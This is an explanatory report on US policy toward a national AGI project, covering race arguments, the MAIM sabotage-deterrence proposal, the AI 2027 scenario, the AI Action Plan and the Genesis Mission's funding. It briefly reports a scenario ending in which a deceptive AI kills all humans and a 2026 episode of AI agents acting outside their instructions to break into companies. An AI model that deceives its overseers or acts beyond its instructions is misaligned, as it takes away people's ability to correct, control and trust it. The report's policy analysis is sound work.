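The weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a president trusted the project's safety work and expected no war, winning might be worth 12, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. In Katzke and Futerman's example of how this could happen, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It races, even though this endangers everyone. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse the decision,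 so the choice to race depends largely on whether inspectors could verify such an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about verification because they thought a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see and which would look different from ordinary commercial ones. That difference looks doubtful after Stargate, since OpenAI needs the same sites for training and for serving customers. An inspector who found such a site would still have to work out what was running on it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that verification would also be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use fewer chips.

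Each of Katzke and Futerman's premises also has a good reply. On military advantage, a government can want the best AI for ordinary economic and military reasons without believing that it would bring total dominance at once, and the paper offers little argument against that kind of race. They acknowledged this motive, describing a general technological lead over China as the dominant aim in Washington. On awareness, they argued that the United States would have no reason to race if China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence. But an American president might race because China had not noticed yet and probably would later. This is close to Michael Kuiken's argument to his fellow commissioners about being surprised.

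In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a similar warning with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejected leaving AI alone, a voluntary worldwide halt, and the commission's Manhattan Project, which it called the "monopoly" strategy. It described the government using the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese citizens. It argued that satellites would easily spot the compound and that China would not wait quietly for the project to succeed.

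"Superintelligence Strategy" predicted that rivals would sabotage a national AGI project, and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival would start with spying. It might then secretly tamper with the training data or the chips, as the Stuxnet computer worm had damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data center or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data center would triple to quintuple the construction time and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

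Hendrycks and his co-authors thought countries would conclude that a bid for monopoly was pointless, since any one rival could decide that the project was too dangerous. They wanted governments to stabilize the standoff by agreeing on what counted as a provocation, building data centers away from cities, and allowing inspections.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on visibility. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a rival watching a training run from outside can't easily tell whether it is about to produce superintelligence or a better chatbot, and might attack too early or too late. In April 2025 David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists his proposal among several responses. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended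 secret sabotage partly because training runs often fail on their own, which would hide the attack. But if the target mistakes sabotage for an ordinary failure, the attack delays that project without deterring the next one.

It is also unclear why the threat should apply only to a government project. China has little reason to care whether a superintelligence belongs to the Pentagon or to OpenAI, and the paper itself describes several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way, so if the argument is right, it applies to the private race too. A federal project would announce its purpose more openly and put more of the chips in one place, but it would also give China a single counterpart to negotiate with. Washington has not started such a project, so the prediction about it remains untested.

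Some later work focused on agreements between countries instead of national projects. In January 2026 Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, a set of working papers on an AGI effort run jointly by governments, but did not plan to continue the work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

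### *AI 2027*: control without ownership

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its forecasters considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the key step, AI that writes code better than the best human engineers, but they were very unsure about the timing. The scenario describes in detail how the government might behave, with Washington gradually moving toward control without quite deciding to take over.

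In the scenario, officials first discuss nationalization in February 2027, after OpenBrain shows them a model almost as good at hacking as the best humans. A staff member writes a memo listing the president's options. Advisers from the technology industry warn that nationalizing OpenBrain would end the benefits it produces, and the president settles for stricter security terms in the company's contract with the Defense Department. China steals the model anyway, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

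By May the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners lose their jobs or are moved aside. So are employees who worry about AI safety, because officials fear they will talk to the press. In August the government wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy. It also draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the data centers of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

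At that point OpenBrain passes the secrecy test, and it passes the goal test because it is openly trying to build superintelligence. It fails the other four because it still directs the research, owns the models and pays for most of the work, and its competitors still have their data centers.

The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, the government deploys the company's AI throughout the military, and the AI, which has been deceiving everyone, eventually kills all humans. In the other, the government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who make the AI safe. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, a committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials ends up with power over humanity's future and happens to use it fairly well. This second ending passes the consolidation test and gives officials a share of command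 and ownership, though private money still seems to pay for most of the project. It also reflects both sides of Forethought's argument, since the merger helps with safety but concentrates power in a handful of people.

The AI Futures Project expected less public money and less formal authority than Aschenbrenner did. It agreed with him that theft by China would draw the security agencies into the company.

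The group was not recommending any of this. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal is nearly the opposite of a national project, because it centers on a system of AI regulation run jointly with China, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains. Axios also reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*.

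### What the AI Action Plan said

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it with David Sacks, the AI adviser, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. Ford (2025) noted in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats American dominance in AI as a foundation of national security. That view resembles Aschenbrenner's, but most of the plan's policies do not resemble his proposals.

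The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three parts, which it calls pillars:

- Innovation covers lighter regulation, open models that anyone can download, AI for science, and wider use of AI in government and the military.
- Infrastructure covers permits for data centers, the power grid, chip factories, skilled workers and cybersecurity.
- International diplomacy and security covers exports of American AI to allies, limits on chip exports to rivals, and tests of the most capable models.

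Counts of the actions in the AI Action Plan differ because many bullet points assign several tasks to several agencies. GovCIO's *One Year Later* gives "more than 90", the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103, and Justin Curl's breakdown by agency gives about 125 to 150.

Trump signed three executive orders to begin carrying out the AI Action Plan, none of which started a project to build a model. According to *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*, the orders directed agencies to buy only ideologically neutral AI models, speed up permits for data centers, and promote exports of American AI. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the title of the neutrality order as "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

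The AI Action Plan never mentions AGI, superintelligence or the Manhattan Project. It compares the contest to the space race and defines winning as having the largest "AI ecosystem", which would let the United States set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It identifies the main obstacle as slow adoption, particularly in large organizations such as hospitals, rather than a shortage of capable models. This suggests the administration did not expect one breakthrough to settle the contest. The plan is closer to the approach that the commission's own analyst later attributed to China.

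The AI Action Plan left nearly all the important decisions to the companies. Under it, the government's job was to create conditions in which "private-sector-led innovation can flourish", and the choice of whether to release a model openly was "fundamentally up to the developer". The entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, accordingly classes the plan as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector.

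The AI Action Plan was, however, less hands-off than the policy *Superintelligence Strategy* had rejected. The paper described supporters of that policy as opposing both safety testing and limits on chip exports, and the plan supports both measures. It also asks officials to explore using location checks on advanced chips to find out whether any have reached hostile countries, which the paper had also suggested.

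### The parts closest to a national project

A few of the recommendations would help a government that later decided to take charge of AGI, and they show how far the administration was willing to go in 2025.

Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models "in partnership with" their developers for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan gave CAISI no power to stop a release. The plan also called for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for testing and analysis, rather than to build a competing model.

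The plan called for new technical standards for military and intelligence data centers so that they could resist the most capable foreign attackers. Aschenbrenner had also wanted extreme security, but at the sites where companies train their models rather than where the government runs finished models on secret data. A company could meet the plan's standard at a government site without changing its own research offices. At those offices, the plan asked the security agencies to work with developers against hackers and disloyal employees, but did not ask for clearances.

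Under the plan, the Defense Department would also seek agreements with cloud providers for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This is the plan's closest equivalent to the commission's DX rating or the contingency plan in *AI 2027*, but it is much milder than either. The department would negotiate the terms in advance, for use in a major conflict, and the providers would keep their data centers. The plan mentions the Defense Production Act only in a passage on manufacturing, which refers to the part of the law that lets the government pay to expand production. The commission had wanted to use the part that gives government orders priority.

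In science, the plan called for automated laboratories that researchers could use through the cloud, with the Energy Department's national laboratories helping to build them. It also called for the world's largest and best collection of scientific data for AI, and for a study of whether to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land. The plan's science section led to the Genesis Mission, which Trump created four months later. The mission puts public money and federal facilities behind AI, as a national project would, but its purpose is to speed up research in other fields.

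The AI Action Plan also made a less noticed recommendation that intelligence agencies collect and share more information on foreign frontier AI projects. Such information could help show whether China was trying to build AGI, which bears on the whole argument about racing. The China commission had published no evidence of this when it asked for a Manhattan Project.

| Test | What the plan provides | Result |
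|---|---|---|
| Goal | Dominance in AI through innovation, wide use and exports, with no mention of AGI | Fail |
| Money | Support for research, while companies pay for the leading models | Fail |
| Command | Companies choose their own research and decide what to release | Fail |
| Consolidation | Help for startups and open models, which would add competitors | Fail |
| Secrecy | Secure sites for government use of AI, with no clearances for company researchers | Fail |
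| Ownership of results | The government buys access to models that companies own | Fail |

The plan fits *Soft Nationalization* better because several of its recommendations match the mild forms of control that Cheng and Katzke had listed, such as contracts, joint work on security and help with testing. These matches support the forecast only weakly because it is so broad.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

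A year after the AI Action Plan was released, GovCIO reported that several of its recommendations had become working programs. The Wilson Center described many official responses, including model evaluations, new standards, grants and requests for information. Progress was uneven on the parts of the plan closest to a national project.

The government acted fastest on the AI Action Plan's science recommendations, through the Genesis Mission. The plan also called for opening federal land to data centers, and OpenAI's Ohio campus was one result.

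Testing expanded, but companies could still refuse it. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework that August, weeks after AI agents acting outside their instructions broke into companies. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge how demanding the tests were.

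The two military recommendations are harder to trace. No clear public evidence shows that agencies have issued the standards for high-security data centers, or that the Defense Department has signed agreements for emergency access to compute. Either could exist and be classified. The agreements would matter most, because they would settle in advance who gets compute in a crisis, and a president with those agreements in place would have less need to seize anything.

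In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote that the White House had departed from the plan in responding to security threats from AI, leaving markets uncertain about what it would do next.

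## The Genesis Mission: a federal program for AI in science

On November 24, 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI. It grew out of the science recommendations in the AI Action Plan. It is a public program with a federal director, unlike Stargate, and it funds research, which the Action Plan did not do. On its face, this makes it the closest program yet to the government project that Aschenbrenner forecast.

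Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". According to McKenzie (2025), administration officials went further when they presented the order, comparing the mission in scale to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Only the comparison of scale can really be checked, and so far Genesis is a small program.

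### What the order set up

The order makes Energy Secretary Chris Wright responsible for carrying out the mission, while Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Wright may appoint someone to run the mission day to day, and its director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM. Later documents differ on who is in charge. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the mission as led by the White House, while the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), published for the first anniversary, describes it as led by the department.

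The department has to build and run the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that scientists across the country can use. The order lists six parts:

- supercomputers at the national laboratories and secure cloud computing, to train and run models
- AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps, to explore designs, judge experiments and automate routine work
- software for prediction, simulation and design
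- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to narrower uses
- access to federal, commercial and open data, and to synthetic data from the department's own computers
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct

The government's scientific datasets may well be the most valuable part of the Genesis Mission. The order describes them as the largest such collection in the world, and decades of public funding went into them. A frontier company can't easily buy the national laboratories' data the way it can buy more chips.

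Wright also had to list at least 20 "challenges" for the platform to work on, in fields that had to include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Most of these fields are close to industry. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the mission, sees the list as a quiet demotion of the basic sciences.

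The order lets companies and universities join as partners on terms the department will write. Wright has to produce standard agreements for sharing data and models, and rules for vetting everyone who wants access. He also has to set a policy on who owns discoveries, including those from AI-directed experiments, and who may license and sell them. The order doesn't specify what that policy should be, which matters for the sixth test.

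The order also provides no money, because a president can't appropriate any. It makes its instructions conditional on available funding from Congress in seven places. It directs Wright to identify the computers that the government and its partners already have, but it doesn't direct him to buy new ones.

### The goal is faster science

The order establishes Genesis to "accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". It never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The closest it comes is expressing hope for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which could include better chatbots as well as AGI, and the models it calls for are specific to particular sciences. *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026), a July 2026 slide deck from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes the mission's goal in similar terms,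 as faster discovery and stronger economic and security leadership. The Department of Energy describes the mission on its website as "AI for discovery, not automation".

The target people usually quote, a doubling within a decade, comes from a press release the department issued with the order, not from the order itself. The release promised to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering, but the White House has since described the aim as doubling research output. A country can double its output by paying for twice as many scientists, while productivity rises only if each scientist or dollar produces more. Either target would require growth of about 7% a year for ten years. It is unclear how anyone would measure progress, since papers, patents and new products can all increase without science getting better. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double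 R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Gil had many measures in mind, including the creation of frontier models tailored to science.

The recent documents could easily mislead someone who reads them first, because since September 2026 the executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the department's latest round of research grants, which are for projects on fusion reactors, enzymes, geothermal energy and microchips. None of these projects is an attempt to build superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

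Gil does talk about a race with China. At an event in April 2026, he warned of "strategic surprise" and of damage from which the country could not recover (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Michael Kuiken had used nearly the same argument when he proposed the AGI program to the China commission. But Gil was talking about who would use AI best in science, and a country could win that contest without building the most capable general model.

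### One project, from data to result

One of the October awards went to a team led by the University of California San Diego that works on the structure of RNA. Cells use RNA to carry genetic instructions, but an RNA molecule also folds into a shape that affects what it does. A model that could predict the shape from the sequence of chemical letters would help people engineer hardier crops or useful microbes. But biologists know the shapes of far fewer RNAs than proteins, so there isn't enough data to train a good model.

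A member of the team would start by signing in to the platform. Oak Ridge and other laboratories spent months on this step because each institution has its own accounts and security rules. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), users can then use the frontier companies' models through a "Model Access Gateway" without buying access themselves. They can also use simulation agents and the laboratories' datasets, or connect their own tools.

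The team next plans to make the database of known RNA structures five times larger, and it has to put all the data into a consistent form that a model can learn from. On the platform, this work would happen in the American Science Cloud. NLR's *Genesis Mission*, from a national laboratory in Colorado that helps to build the cloud, describes it as a place to prepare datasets, train models, run simulations and control scientific instruments. Gil has admitted that the mission as a whole still has a huge amount of data preparation to do.

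The team can use the larger database to train a model to predict shapes. The team would test the model on known structures held back from training, then use it in reverse to propose new sequences that should fold in a useful way.

Robots in an automated laboratory would then make the most promising sequences and measure how they fold. The team would add those measurements, including the failures, to the database and retrain the model before the next round. This is usually called a closed loop. The San Diego award covers the database and the models, but the department did not mention an automated laboratory when it announced the award. The laboratory step described here is based on Predicting Living Systems, one of the mission's wider challenges, which combines datasets, models and autonomous laboratories in this way.

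The result would be an RNA that does something useful inside a living plant. The speed-up mostly ends there, because the plant still has to grow. A program meant to double the productivity of science will keep running into steps like this one, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

Closing the loop also means a person may no longer review each experiment before it runs. This is harmless for most crop experiments but riskier for those involving pathogens. LawAI, a legal research institute, saw the order as a chance to modernize the oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

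### Who trains the models

Genesis researchers use two kinds of model. The general ones, which write code and plan experiments, come from the frontier companies. Those companies paid to train them for their own purposes, and Genesis is in effect a customer paying less than full price.

Researchers at the national laboratories are training AI models for science. The main group is the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported that Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago received $30 million for it. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) describes its job as building "self-improving AI models" from the department's data. The phrase seems to mean science models that get better as experiments produce more data, rather than the kind of self-improving AI described in *AI 2027*. Another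 37 awards pay for teams to organize existing data and refine models, and 14 more go to robotics and automated laboratories. NLR's *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research to Strengthen US Grid* explains that researchers at the Colorado laboratory had already built a language model for power grid operators and now work on models for energy materials.

For comparison, $30 million would pay for about a thousandth of the equipment at OpenAI's Abilene site.

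The department's computers are also small by the standards of a frontier company. The department brought the first Genesis supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge in less than a year. Lockwood calls Lux "modest", with about 10,000 AMD chips, and lists a similar machine for Argonne, Equinox, with about 10,000 Nvidia chips. Going by the makers' specifications, each of these chips has roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s. Lux is therefore equivalent to about 25,000 H100s, compared with about a million at Abilene. Nvidia has announced a much larger machine for Argonne, Solstice, with 100,000 chips. By the same rough conversion, it would be a quarter the size of Abilene, which is one of OpenAI's smaller planned sites.

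The government does own some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but it built them for simulations that need very precise arithmetic, while AI mostly needs a great deal of imprecise arithmetic. Gil told Nextgov that the department needed a new generation of AI supercomputers alongside the old ones, and in April he described a gap in the government's AI computing. Slides from the DOE Office of Science's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) list the new machines as partnerships, Lux with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle's cloud business and Nvidia.

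Genesis could still succeed at its own goal, because a model of RNA or of the power grid needs far less computing than a general one. AlphaFold, the protein model that won two of its makers a Nobel Prize, needed a tiny fraction of the computing that companies now use for a chatbot. But nobody could train a frontier model on Lux, let alone an AGI.

### The first year

The order set a series of deadlines, counted in days from the signature.

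| Deadline | Task | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 challenges | The department published 26 on February 12 |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify the computers available | The department showed a list in late March |
| March 24 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan for more | No clear record |
| July 22 (240 days) | Review laboratories that AI could direct | No clear record of the review |
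| August 21 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first version on at least one challenge | A recorded demonstration on July 22 |
| November 24 (one year) | Report to the president | A public fact sheet on the same day |

Most of these tasks are internal, so a blank in the last column doesn't mean that the department missed the deadline. For example, Zhang (2026), in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, recorded that the list required by the first task was published 80 days after the order. Wright only had to send the list to Kratsios within 60 days, and Kratsios then had 30 more to expand it, so both may have met their deadlines.

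The July demonstration matters most. It was a video, shown a month before the deadline at a summit in a Washington hotel, after several delays that day. FedScoop reported that some of the audience were a little disappointed and others were impressed, including the director of a laboratory whose staff had built some of the components. The order asked only that the department "seek to demonstrate" a working platform, so the department probably met the deadline, but a video can't show how well the platform works when 278 teams use it.

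The Department of Energy also announced those teams at the summit. In March it had offered $293 million for research projects and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. It selected 278, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. Companies take part in many more projects than they lead, and they are the largest group of participants, with 157 of the 342 institutions.

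Nearly all of the awards are small. Phase I projects receive $500,000 to $750,000, and Lockwood gives them six to nine months, which he thinks is enough to show "the inkling of a good idea". Phase II projects normally receive $6 million to $15 million over three years. The main exception is Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory, which receives $60 million. It has 32 partners, and the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* reports that it aims to halve both the development time and the running cost of a nuclear reactor.

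In October the department added 12 Phase II awards, worth $159 million, and six more in Phase I. It now counts 297 projects at 369 institutions, though its two announcements add up to 296 projects. The list of challenges has also grown from 26 to 33. The list includes designing and testing parts for nuclear weapons faster.

As of early December 2026, no discovery from these projects appears to have been published and checked by outsiders. The milestones at the top of the anniversary fact sheet are projects launched, resources secured and a supercomputer switched on, all inputs to research. The fact sheet describes the projects themselves in the future tense. For instance, GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, "will" simulate up to a billion situations on the power grid in a day. When Gil announced the October awards, he said the Phase II teams had already shown what was possible,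 but he named no finding.

It would be unfair to make too much of this, because small projects that began in late July at the earliest and last six to nine months are not due to finish before 2027. The order requires the annual report to the president to cover "measurable scientific advances", so the second report should be a better test than the first, if it is published.

### New money and relabelled money

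The totals that officials give for Genesis mix several kinds of money, and some of it isn't money at all.

| Amount | What it is | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million, December 2025 | Awards for the science cloud, ModCon and other AI research | Mostly from existing budgets |
| $293 million, March 2026 | The competition for project teams | Mostly from existing budgets |
| $265 million | Funds for AI in science and nuclear security from a 2025 law | Yes, though the first two rows may include part of it |
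| Over $5 billion, July 2026 | Pledges from about 15 federal agencies | Partly existing programs, partly funds Congress had not approved |
| $2.5 billion, by November 2026 | Company products and computing | Yes, but in kind |

*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, published by IFP, a think tank that broadly supports the idea, finds that most of the first two sums came from the department's regular annual budget. The exception is money from the tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, which Congress passed in July 2025, before Genesis existed. That law gave the department $150 million for civilian work on AI in science and $115 million for its nuclear security branch.

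Lockwood says more bluntly that the department "recolored" money it already had. The $320 million in December included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing program dating from 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego that has run since the 1980s. As he understands it, the department took the $293 million from its own offices' research budgets and then invited the same researchers to compete for it. He can't document this, but it fits IFP's more careful account.

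The $5 billion pledge is harder to break down. The White House included "research awards, funding opportunities, specialized scientific datasets, and research facilities" among the agencies' contributions, and sharing a dataset it already has costs an agency little. The largest part that anyone has itemized comes from the Defense Department. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that the department was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. Congress had not passed the 2027 budget when the department promised the money. NASA's administrator estimated his agency's share at more than $100 million over the next few years.

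Companies have contributed mainly through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February 2026 and which had about 70 members by November. Their commitments rose from $800 million in July to $2.4 billion in October. The largest were $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The commitments are tools and computing credits, which the companies presumably value at about the price a customer would pay. A credit for a billion dollars of computing may cost the company much less than that to provide. The contributions are also good marketing, since a scientist who has spent three years building tools around one company's model is likely to keep using it.

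For the 2027 budget year, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's new Office of AI and Quantum. Some of this was for new AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications. Both chambers of Congress refused the request. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that the Senate's draft instead sets a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released that draft on November 12 with four other funding bills. The ceiling allows the department to spend up to that amount but doesn't guarantee that it will, and it limits how much money can move into Genesis from elsewhere.

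A stopgap law holds the department's spending at 2026 levels until midnight on December 11, 2026. Congress appears not to have passed a final bill by December 5.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of the economy that would be worth about $122 billion a year today. The Senate's ceiling is less than half of one percent of that. OpenAI plans to spend about the same amount as the ceiling, an average of $469 million, on compute each day from 2026 to 2030.

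Gil told Wilkinson that a shortage of funding was keeping the program from having the impact it should. The department has not said how much the whole program should cost, and in April one official told FedScoop that it had been hard to define how much funding they needed.

### Whether Genesis took money from other research

If most of the Genesis Mission's money is not new, it previously funded other work. The Energy Department's Office of Science spends more than $8 billion a year and is the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. It pays for particle accelerators, X-ray sources and a good deal of university physics. *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (Cho, 2026) reports that the office told researchers in March 2026 that it would merge the two programs, and that many of them feared both fields were losing out to AI. "We can't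 abandon the rest of science," an anonymous observer of the department told Cho for another article. The blog Granted AI reports that nuclear physics grants fell 18% in 2026, to $196 million, but it is a weak source with an interest in worrying applicants. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the money went to Genesis.

The White House's budget request for 2027 is better evidence. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the total for all the offices under Gil at $8.38 billion, only $116 million more than in 2026. If that total includes the $1.2 billion for the new AI office, as it seems to, about nine-tenths of the office's budget had to come from existing programs. Some of those programs may have moved to the new office with their staff, and others would have closed. AIP found that the request would shut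 a large facility for atmospheric measurements and end most of the department's management of earth and environmental data, even though the administration wants to train AI on federal data.

Other agencies faced deeper cuts. Asad Ramzanali, who worked in the White House science office under President Biden, told Liu that funding the Genesis challenges was good, but he was worried by the same budget's proposal to cut the National Science Foundation by 55%, to about $4 billion. The foundation has funded basic AI research for decades.

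*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "diverting." A grant that pays a physicist to use AI on a physics problem is still a physics grant, and by that standard the San Diego team and the particle physicists at MIT who won an October award have lost nothing to AI. Even so, if Lockwood is right about where the $293 million came from, researchers who used to have fairly steady support had to enter a contest with more than 5,000 submissions and about 300 winners. Most of them will have lost, and those who won often got less than a year of funding.

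Congress has mostly spared the department the choice so far, by refusing the request that would have forced it.

### Genesis on the six tests

| Test | The Genesis Mission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Faster scientific research, with no mention of AGI | Fail |
| Money | Federal pledges about twice as large as the companies' contributions | Probably pass |
| Command | The department sets the challenges and chooses the projects | Pass |
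| Consolidation | Rival companies contribute tools and go on competing | Fail |
| Secrecy | Open to universities, companies and foreign partners | Fail |
| Ownership of results | Companies keep their models, and terms for the rest vary | Unclear |

Genesis fails the first test, which matters most. It has a federal director and federal funding, so it is a government-led project by any ordinary standard, but its purpose is to apply AI to science rather than to build AGI.

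Whether the government or industry is contributing more money depends on whether federal pledges or awards are counted. Federal agencies have pledged twice as much as industry, but the companies' $2.5 billion exceeds what the department itself had awarded by the autumn, even after a heavy discount for generous pricing. Neither comparison includes what the companies spent to train the models that Genesis researchers use.

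The Genesis Mission meets the command criterion, with a qualification. Gil's department decides which problems matter and which teams continue to a second phase, and it can withdraw a selection before it signs the award. Research agencies normally have this kind of control, but it is much weaker than that of Leslie Groves, who told contractors when a plant had to be running. Gil's authority is also limited to the program, so he has no say in what OpenAI and Nvidia train next, even though both belong to the consortium.

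Some of the work on nuclear weapons is no doubt secret, and the order requires partners to follow the rules on classified material. The rest is about as open as other government research. According to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, the department agreed with Japan in June 2026 on a $1 billion joint research effort, starting with automated laboratories. Congress may restrict access slightly. In July the House passed a defense bill that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public parts of the national laboratories, but the Senate had not yet acted on it.

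Ownership is unclear because Genesis produces many different things. The government owns much of the data and most of the national laboratories. A university that invents something with a federal grant can usually keep the patent, and a company that offers a model through the gateway still owns it and can presumably withdraw it. If a frontier company built an AGI, scientists on the platform might be among the first to use it, but the government would have no more claim to it than any other customer.

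## Federal influence over private AI models in 2026

On the Genesis platform, the government is a customer of the frontier companies. It gets a good discount but has no influence over what they build. During 2026, officials gained some influence over how the companies release and sell their models. Congress passed no law for this purpose. Officials relied on purchasing rules, export controls, requests and a few threats, which do not appear to be parts of a single plan.

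### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. The military came to use its model, Claude, fairly widely, often through software from the defense company Palantir. In January 2026 the two sides fell out over how the military could use it. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

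The wording matters even if the Pentagon had no plans to do either thing. The department's version limits Claude only by law, and in practice the government's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows. Anthropic's version adds two limits set by a private company. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department set the terms. In February, news outlets reported that the military had used Claude during the US intervention in Venezuela, and Anthropic said it would reassess the partnership.

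Officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contracts, label the company a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply a model on the government's terms. The last two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label is for suppliers the country cannot safely rely on and the act is for goods it urgently needs.

After Anthropic refused, the department canceled the company's contracts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI quickly signed an agreement with the Pentagon, reportedly without the limits Anthropic had wanted.

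The lost contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, 10,000 times the contract's value. The label could do more harm than the loss of the contract, because it also restricts what defense contractors may use for Pentagon work. It led at least one investor, 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., to drop a planned investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

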